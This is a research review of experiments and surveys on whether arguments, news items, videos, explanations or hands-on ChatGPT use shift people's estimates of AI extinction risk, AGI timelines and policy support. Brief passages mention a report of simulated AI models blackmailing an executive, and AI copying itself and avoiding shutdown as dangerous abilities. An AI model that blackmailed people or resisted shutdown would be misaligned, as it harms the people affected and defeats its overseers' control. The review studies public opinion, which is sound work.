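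Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Menon and Zhang recorded only stated support for policies, so even if their vignettes had raised that support by a few points, this would have been little evidence of whether anyone would act.

### Why did the statements work when the dates didn't?

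The most obvious difference is that the politician in each statement said what to do. People who read the pessimistic statement learned that AI would take jobs and that policies could protect workers, and were then asked whether politicians should intervene. With the 2026 vignette, readers had to work out for themselves what the date implied for a universal basic income.

But the optimistic and pessimistic statements also gave opposite accounts of what AI would do to people, while all three dated vignettes described the same threat. Being told that AI will create jobs rather than destroy them should change policy views more than being told that it will destroy them in 2026 rather than 2060. Each statement also paired its forecast with a matching promise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A pessimistic forecast alone might have had the same effect as the full statement.

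The two studies also measured policy views differently. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, whereas Battiston and colleagues got their clearest results on whether politicians should intervene at all. Their results were much less clear when they asked people to choose among nine policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, though some of these effects were of borderline statistical significance. If even the optimistic statement increases support for redistribution, people may be responding to the topic of AI rather than to the argument.

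Support for a few specific policies did change with what the politician said. People who read the pessimistic statement favored taxing robots more than those who read the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points. The tax credit results fit the idea that a promise matters, since the politician in those two statements had proposed something similar.

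Sample size probably also explains part of the difference. Battiston and colleagues had 3,304 people in the control group and an average of about 2,700 for each statement. If Menon and Zhang had asked groups of 610 a similar yes-or-no question, they would have missed a real 2.6-point effect more than 80% of the time and a real 6.7-point effect about a third of the time. Telling people a date could therefore have as large an effect as the optimistic statement without Menon and Zhang detecting it.

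One experiment could resolve most of this uncertainty. Researchers would give some people a date, some a policy promise, some both and some neither, and keep the rest of the text the same. They would then ask everyone about intervention in general and about particular policies. If the promise alone changed views as much as the promise with a date, the date would be adding nothing.

### What neither study measured

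Neither study shows whether a short text changes when people expect AGI. Battiston and colleagues asked how AI would affect employment, and none of the effects they report concerns a date. Menon and Zhang came closer by asking when jobs would be automated, but those answers also depend on what people think regulators will allow and how special they think their own jobs are.

If a survey asked for an AGI date after a vignette, someone who had just read "2030" might answer "2032" because the number was still in their head, even if they found the forecast silly. A follow-up some weeks later would help here too, as would asking people what they would do differently if they believed the date.

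Surveys can also vary the date without asking anyone to believe a forecast. GovAI's *Trend across time* describes how Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly varied the wording because the original question gave no time frame. A question like this measures existing expectations, so it could show whether people distinguish between ten years and fifty when they think about AI, but not whether an expert's date would change those expectations. If people don't make that distinction, changing the year in a vignette would be unlikely to affect their answers.

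## Do arguments about AI's dangers change people's estimates?

Short arguments about AI's dangers tend to raise people's estimates of the risk, but only by a few percentage points on average, and researchers have mostly measured the change within an hour. Listing counterarguments below an argument can lower estimates instead. Sceptical forecasters who discussed the subject for two months barely changed their estimates.

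These studies measured concern about AI or estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. None tested whether an argument changed when people expect advanced AI. They are still the nearest large body of evidence on short arguments, because participants do almost the same thing as they would if asked for a date. They read or watch something for a few minutes, then give a number for a future event they have probably thought little about. Far fewer researchers have asked for dates, and when Menon and Zhang did, giving people an earlier date barely changed when they expected machines to take over jobs.

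Risk estimates can also depend on when people expect AI to arrive. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20% chance of killing everyone before the century ends. They should put the risk of extinction from AI this century at 10%. An argument that convinced them AGI was certain to arrive by 2100 would double this to 20%, even if they thought AGI no more dangerous than before. So if researchers ask about "the next century" and estimates rise, they can't tell whether people expect AI sooner or fear it more. If they ask instead what would happen once humanity has very advanced AI, the answer doesn't have to depend on the arrival date, and people who expect it in 2030 can give the same answer as people who expect it in 2300.

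### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

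In the main poll, 20% of participants (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so the poll is only weak evidence that the arguments tended to raise people's estimates.

AI Impacts gives the average rise as "about 1.3%" without saying whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the starting figure. The mean estimate was 24%, so the rise was small either way, to about 25.3% if the figure is in percentage points or 24.3% if it is a proportion. Percentage points seem more likely, because averaging changes in percentage answers usually gives a result in percentage points.

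People who gave their estimates with a slider changed them more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or chose a range. It's hard to set a slider to the same number twice, so some of these changes were probably accidental. Before reading any argument, people who chose a range gave much lower estimates than the other groups. Their options included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

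One of the eleven texts was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from bottom for raising estimates, above two of the real arguments, and third from top for how compelling people found it. People may have rated it highly because they agreed that AI will change music, but then a high rating doesn't show that an argument persuaded anyone of the danger. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

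The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. A reader of the post suggested that people moved towards the example number, and the figures fit this. The median estimate was 11%, so at least half of the participants were probably more worried than the experts they read about, and the argument gave them a reason to be less worried.

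Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a new and dangerous kind of agent came next. But only about 45 people read each text, and only about a third of them would have changed their answer, so another poll could easily produce a different order.

### When people also see the other side

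AI Impacts ran four polls because the first gave a confusing result, in which people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk. AI Impacts now thinks the cause was a list of counterarguments under each argument. Among people who saw these lists, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split that lopsided among the 28 people who changed their estimate would happen only about once in 80 polls. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

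AI Impacts changed the text between polls rather than randomly assigning people to different versions, so other differences between the polls could have contributed to the result. Very few people saw the counterarguments. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because its direction changed, not just its size.

Participants may have found the counterarguments more convincing than the arguments, or the counterarguments may have influenced them more because they came last, just before the second estimate. A reader of the post proposed following each counterargument with a reply. If estimates then rose again, that would suggest people were mostly swayed by whatever they read last.

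Lowering an estimate can be reasonable. Someone who has never thought about the question might say 24%, then settle on 10% after learning that there are serious objections.

Specialists disagree about whether AI's abilities will keep growing, so a fair explanation of METR's time horizons has to mention that growth may level off. Judging by this result, researchers who leave this out when testing explanations of AI timelines will probably see a larger effect than an accurate text would have, and might even get the direction of the effect wrong.

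### News items and a larger rise

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of such risks, reported a much larger rise in 2023. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the group, each with 50 American or Dutch adults from the survey platform Prolific. Everyone in a survey saw the same news item or video about AI's dangers, and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century before and after seeing it. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or about half of the starting estimate, although the Observatory calls it 6.8%.

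Participants also listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. On average across the ten surveys, 40% of people added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64%. This result is harder to interpret because someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked for causes of extinction, whether or not the video convinced them.

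The Observatory also counted a person's awareness as raised if their estimate went up, and treated a decrease the same as no change. By that rule, AI Impacts' main poll raised the awareness of 20% of its participants, even though another 15% lowered their estimates. The change in the mean is a better measure because it reflects decreases as well as increases.

The surveys had no control group, so people's estimates might have changed just because they thought about the question again. People's first answer to an unfamiliar question may be careless, and a few minutes spent thinking about human extinction could raise their second answer, whatever they had watched. News events can't explain the change, because it happened within one sitting.

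Demand effects are also likely, because people who are asked about AI and extinction, shown a video about it and then asked again can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The risk is even greater when researchers ask people directly whether a text changed their minds. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In AI Impacts' main poll, only 35% of people changed their estimate, and nearly half of those lowered it. The texts and samples differed, but people can easily report a change of mind that wouldn't appear in their estimates.

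The Observatory did not check whether the effect lasted. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

### Why one rise was five times the other

| | AI Impacts, main poll | Existential Risk Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 Americans | 500 Americans and Dutch people |
| What they saw | One short written argument | One news article or video |
| What they estimated | Extinction or disempowerment, if humanity develops very advanced AI | Extinction caused by AI in the next century |
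| Mean estimate | About 24% | 13.5% before, 20.3% after |
| Average change | +1.3, probably percentage points | +6.8 percentage points |

Both groups asked the same people the same question twice, so both results could have been raised by people reconsidering their answers or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. These effects would explain the difference between the results only if they were stronger in the Observatory's surveys. They may have been, since respondents could probably tell the purpose of a professional news report more easily than that of a paragraph from a list of arguments.

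Part of the difference probably comes from the videos, which raised estimates by 4.8 points more than the articles did. If equal numbers of people watched and read, the videos raised estimates by about 9.2 points and the articles by about 4.4. The articles would still have had more than three times the effect of AI Impacts' arguments.

The questions also differed. The Observatory asked about the next century, so a news item that made AGI seem closer would raise people's estimates, whereas AI Impacts had removed the arrival date from its question. Some of the Observatory's larger effect could therefore come from people expecting AGI sooner, but the Observatory didn't ask when they expected it.

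AI Impacts' participants also had another year to hear warnings about AI, including the May 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies. People have less reason to change their answer when they have already heard the argument.

### Headlines tested against a control group

Larger experiments with control groups also found an effect, though a small one. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each treatment group saw five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that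 they would differ in content but not in tone.

In the first experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points. These effects are about 6% to 7% of the scale's four-point range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the difference was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range.

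The result on the longer scale was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The two results on the shorter scale remained significant after the correction.

The capability question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone could think AI capable of causing a catastrophe but very unlikely to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked separately how large the impact would be and how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. The ten-year question comes closest to asking about timing, but they report how the existential headlines affected the answers only for immediate harms, where they found no consistent change.

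The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The results showed no consistent sign that it does. One experiment suggested that headlines about existential risk made immediate harms seem less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but a larger follow-up experiment did not repeat this result. With or without the headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

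In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Because headlines about extinction contain no evidence about immediate harms such as biased hiring software, they may have made people gloomier about AI in general. However, the increase was not statistically significant in the third experiment after correction. Because the control group saw no headlines, some of the effect on existential risk could still come from participants trying to be helpful.

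### Frightening people without informing them

Different descriptions of the same danger can have different effects. For an honours thesis, a student and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the size of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

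Every story raised concern, and the stories about a single victim raised it more. The overall rise in concern has the same weaknesses as the Observatory's. The difference between the versions is more convincing, because readers of either version could guess that the researchers expected them to become more worried. Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that their vividness explained the extra concern.

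Readers worried more after a story about one victim than after statistics, although the statistics gave them more information about how common the harm was. Concern is therefore a poor measure of how much people have learned. The most compelling story described a hypothetical future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the other stories came from news reports. Such a story could make readers much more afraid of AI without giving them any information about when the technology will arrive.

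Fear alone may not change what people want done about AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises a University of Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants. Fear and a credible message mattered most for raising estimates of risk, but showing that regulation could work seemed even more important for increasing support for it. This fits the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a politician's pessimistic forecast, combined with a promise to protect workers, raised demand for political action.

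In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they measured whether messages could move people to act. A message that fails to do that can still raise a reader's estimate of the danger.

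Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that don't connect to their own lives. They suggest that exponential growth bias makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. That is possible, but we can't tell from their ranking of messages which reason is right. Jobs and children are closer to most people's lives than extinction is, so the third reason alone could explain the ranking.

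### An hour of argument at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues expected most of the public to dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". That is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares presented the book at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, asking, for example, whether language models might be easier to make safe because they learn from human writing.

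*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys, and their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

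Kestin and Soares lead with the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. By that measure, the event looks about three times as persuasive as it does by the mean. But people answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two adjacent ranges, "40–60%" and "60–80%". With ranges this wide, a few people switching to the next range can move the median by 20 points.

The size of the change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about these arguments. One person had heard nothing and is missing from the table.

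| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for experts comes from only two people who lowered their estimates, and Kestin and Soares treat it as weak evidence. The pattern among the other groups is clearer. The obvious explanation is that more of what newcomers heard was new to them. The experts here were people who said they were experts on arguments about existential risk, which is different from knowing how to build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that many of them are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

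However, people rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had heard surprising arguments there might decide that they had known only "a little", while someone who had heard nothing surprising might say "a great deal". The event could therefore have created part of the pattern. Kestin and Soares could have avoided this by asking about familiarity in the first survey.

People who had already heard a great deal about the arguments arrived with estimates no higher than the newcomers'. This is also puzzling, because they should have started higher if hearing the arguments raises estimates permanently. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading may come across good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk with this title may also be unusually worried already.

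The audience was already worried about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's mean estimate of the risk was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the researchers, unlike the audience, weren't told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right that most people would dismiss the message, because this audience was not representative of the public.

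Forty people answered the survey before the event but not the one after it. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the answers of the 89 who remained would make the event look more persuasive than it was.

Kestin and Soares, who were measuring the effect of their own event, acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. People whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their minds. But people swayed by a good speaker rather than by the arguments would probably become more confident too.

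Estimates rose at Harvard despite counterarguments, whereas counterarguments seem to have lowered them in AI Impacts' polls. One possible reason is that Soares could answer each counterargument, much as the reader of AI Impacts' post had proposed. The Harvard audience was also friendlier, and it had listened to Soares for about 13 minutes before Kestin raised any counterarguments, while AI Impacts' participants had read only a short text. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing randomly assigned groups a recording of the event with the counterarguments, with the counterarguments and replies, or with neither.

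### Months of argument between forecasters

People who have thought hard about the risk and disagree about it are much harder to persuade. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement about AI. The experts thought AI was much more likely to cause extinction than the superforecasters did, and the superforecasters were largely unpersuaded.

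Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

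The experts had a better record than the superforecasters on AI progress, which is evidence against the idea that the superforecasters resisted the experts' arguments because they understood AI's prospects better. But this record doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to how much long-term risk they saw. The groups also disagreed about timelines. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

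In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading and discussing the subject in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

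The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start of the project to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Each median moved by a fifth of its original value, and the concerned group's was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project.

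Lack of effort doesn't explain this, and neither does simple misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the results concluded that the arguments probably weren't good enough, because they couldn't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. That is a fair reason to doubt the arguments. But the same people had shown in the tournament that they could underestimate how fast AI would progress, and the sceptics' arguments didn't bring the concerned group close to 0.12% either.

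Small changes in belief may also be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had worked with academic opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory but often came away with a more detailed view of the problem.

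Differences in timelines explained little of the disagreement over AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A person can therefore expect powerful AI this century and still reject nearly everything in an argument about its dangers. Researchers who measure only beliefs about risk could miss a large change in timelines, or mistake a change in fear for a change in timelines.

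The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 percentage points. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their views, so some participants might be waiting for one another. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their estimates if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in a real system, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

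## Does explaining how AI works, or showing what it can do, change views?

Explaining AI can change what people know about it, what kind of thing they think it is, or what they expect it to do. In one experiment, a video about how chatbots choose their next word did not lower people's ratings of a chatbot's mental abilities. In another, reading several pages about language models hardly changed whether people expected AI to match doctors within 10 to 20 years. Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and did not, on average, make them more worried about their jobs. None of these experiments measured when people expected AGI to arrive.

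### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments with videos about language models. In the first, in November 2024, researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI or computing to watch one of three videos or none, with just under 120 people in each group. The videos lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and a passage on how models learn from data. They differed in only one section, which explained how a model produces text (the "machine" video), how to get useful answers from one ("tool"), or how a model could be a social partner with intentions of its own ("companion").

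The machine video explained that chatbots answer by predicting the next word, which only 28% of Searchlight's respondents had recognised. Its example was the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains".

Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group's average was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. Companion viewers gave higher ratings both for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and memory (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones, which included having intentions (2.15 against 1.62). The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own. The pictures may have contributed, because the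 companion video showed the model as a robot and the other two showed it as a box.

People who had watched the machine video, which explained the mechanism, rated models' mental capacities about as highly as people who had watched nothing. Emotion ratings were already so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly fall. But cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, and the published margins of error suggest that the study would usually have detected a drop of 0.3 points or more.

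People who watched the machine video may not have understood it. The researchers kept them on each page for the length of the video and asked them to name one thing they had learned, but the attention check only tested whether they remembered which capacities the survey had listed. The video may have had no effect either because the mechanism didn't matter to people or because they hadn't understood it.

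The script may also have undercut its own explanation by comparing models to people. To explain "attention", the step in which a model weighs clues from the text, the narrator asked viewers what they had paid attention to in the summer example and said that a model works similarly. Viewers could reasonably conclude that a model reads a sentence somewhat as they do. Viewers who fully understood the explanation could also still rate a model highly for "doing computations" or "remembering things", because a system that predicts words may well do both.

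People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48 on the seven-point scale) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. People who watched any of the three short videos were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities, though the machine and tool videos did not change the ratings themselves.

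### Trusting answers that contradict themselves

The second experiment, in August 2025, tested whether the videos affected how 604 new participants used a language model's answers. Each person answered eight obscure two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious model whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

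People agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, whichever video they had watched. But contradictions reduced agreement more among those who had seen the machine video. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. An explanation can therefore make people slightly more careful with AI without changing their ideas about its mind. This caution didn't necessarily make them more accurate, because half of the contradictory answers were correct.

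The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. But the average rating for cognitive capacities across all groups was lower than in the first experiment (5.22 against 5.58), although language models had improved in the nine months between the two. The researchers suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. The samples may also not be comparable, because the researchers screened participants in the second experiment by how often they used language models, not by how much they knew about AI, as in the first. Either way, how intelligent people think a chatbot is seems to be a poor guide to whether they think AI is progressing.

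### Human-like wording and a packet about catastrophe

Critics of AI coverage often object that phrases such as "the model thinks" may lead readers to overestimate the technology. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of published articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

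Each set of articles had two versions with the same content but different wording. In the set on language models, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues compared the versions on 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace human experts and whether it is good for society.

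The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the wording has an effect and that it doesn't. When they combined the two technologies, the data fit "no effect" at least 3.8 times better for 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the last was inconclusive. Their calculation assumed that a real effect would typically be about an eighth of the scale, so a much smaller one could still exist. They also measured views only right after a single reading, while people normally read such phrases over many years.

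Unlike the video experiments, this one properly tested comprehension. Participants answered three questions after each article, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. The packet about language models lost 25 of 200 readers in the human-like version and 38 of 200 in the plain version. If most of these readers were lost because they failed the test, human-like wording such as "the model thinks" may have made the explanation easier to follow, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

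The exclusions also weaken the experiment a little, because the remaining groups are no longer fully random. Before reading, the remaining participants given the plain packet already had a less positive view of AI's effect on society than those given the human-like one (1.84 against 2.20 on a five-point scale). Comparing changes rather than final answers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

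A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models blackmailed an executive. The group's average view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on the five-point scale, while the other four groups' views rose slightly. The question was the same before and after, and answering it twice is unlikely to have caused the drop, since the other groups also did so and their views didn't fall.

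The Doomsday packet probably also reduced its readers' confidence in safety testing, which fell by 0.32 points among them and rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in the groups given other packets. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, so the fall alone could just mean that the second set was harder to agree with. But every group answered the same two sets, so that would not explain why confidence fell only among Doomsday readers.

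This comparison matters for the questions about losing control of AI because the second set of statements was stronger than the first. The first set included mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included statements such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers, who had read about catastrophe, compared with about 0.7 among people who had read about film recommendation systems and 0.3 to 0.4 among those who had read about language models. Reading about catastrophe therefore seems to have left people more worried about losing control than reading about film recommendations did. A neutral explanation of language models seems to have had the same effect, to a lesser extent.

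People who read the Doomsday packet became gloomier about AI, but their expectations of what it would be able to do did not clearly change. Among readers who gave a definite answer, the share who thought AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years fell from 35% to 31%, which could easily be chance. The share who expected AI to put human experts out of a job rose by about 9 points, but Hou and colleagues class this result as inconclusive, and the question did not include a date.

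### Using ChatGPT

Reading about AI may persuade people less than watching it do their work. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks. They had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complicated document. About half, chosen at random, were encouraged to use ChatGPT, and the rest were told not to.

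Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI, but on average it did neither. People who had used ChatGPT were no more likely to expect AI or other technology to replace them within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

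The result about jobs is less informative than it sounds. Few people in either group thought they were likely to lose their jobs to technology, and Haslberger and colleagues grouped the five possible answers into "likely" and everything else, so someone who moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" would not have counted as more worried. All participants also already had a ChatGPT account, so the control group knew something about what it could do, although 23% of participants said they never used it.

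Results also differed between groups. Among people without a degree, 6% of the control group and 14% of ChatGPT users feared losing their job because they lacked technical skills or because someone else had better skills. Among women, the figures were 13% and 7%, respectively. A short session with a chatbot could plausibly reassure some workers and worry others, but Haslberger and colleagues compared many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

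ChatGPT users were more supportive of government-funded training and placed themselves further left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit from AI themselves but saw that other people might need help. The researchers came up with this explanation after making their original predictions, and the experiment didn't test it directly.

A good experience with a chatbot may also affect people differently from a bad one. Most of the ChatGPT users in Britain found it useful. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, half of Theta's answers were wrong. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already worked through these answers rated models' cognitive capacities about 0.4 and 0.5 points lower on the seven-point scale. There was no reliable drop across all the groups together.

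Even a good experience with AI gives people little basis for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who sees ChatGPT rewrite an email learns what it can do that day, but to judge how fast AI is improving, they would also need to know how well earlier versions did the same task. A worker who was deeply impressed could reasonably conclude either that AI had reached its limit or that it would do the rest of the job next year.

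### Watching AI do your own job

The tasks in the British experiment were ordinary office work, and people whose jobs involve little of it may not have felt threatened. According to Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) instead showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for traditional redistribution.

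Hands-on use of ChatGPT also changed views on restricting AI, so both kinds of demonstration affected how people wanted governments to treat it. But we can't infer from these policy views when people expect advanced AI to arrive. A worker who wants a tax on automation may expect AI to take over in two years or in thirty, or may simply think that companies that replace people should pay for it.

A video of one task also leaves out much of a job. A lawyer who watches a model draft a contract learns that it can draft that contract, but not whether it would notice that a client was hiding something. To make a demonstration accurate, researchers would have to report how often the model succeeds and how they chose the example. Otherwise viewers could expect too much of the model, or too little if the video shows an absurd mistake.

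### Working for an algorithm

Many people encounter AI through decisions that software makes about them. In early 2023, researchers ran a field experiment on Mechanical Turk to test whether such decisions affect political views. They invited 2,375 American workers to do paid tasks, and 1,502 completed the final survey. They told each worker that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided which task the worker would get. Some workers, chosen at random, received the better-paid task, which most people wanted, and others were told they were less suitable for it, although everyone actually did the same work.

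Having an algorithm as a boss did not change whether workers wanted algorithms, rather than people, to make public decisions such as where police patrol or who receives parole or food stamps. This was true even of workers the algorithm had turned down. Workers had noticed whether their boss was a person or an algorithm, and those who worked for the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the task, but they apparently didn't see this experience as a reason to change their views on public decisions.

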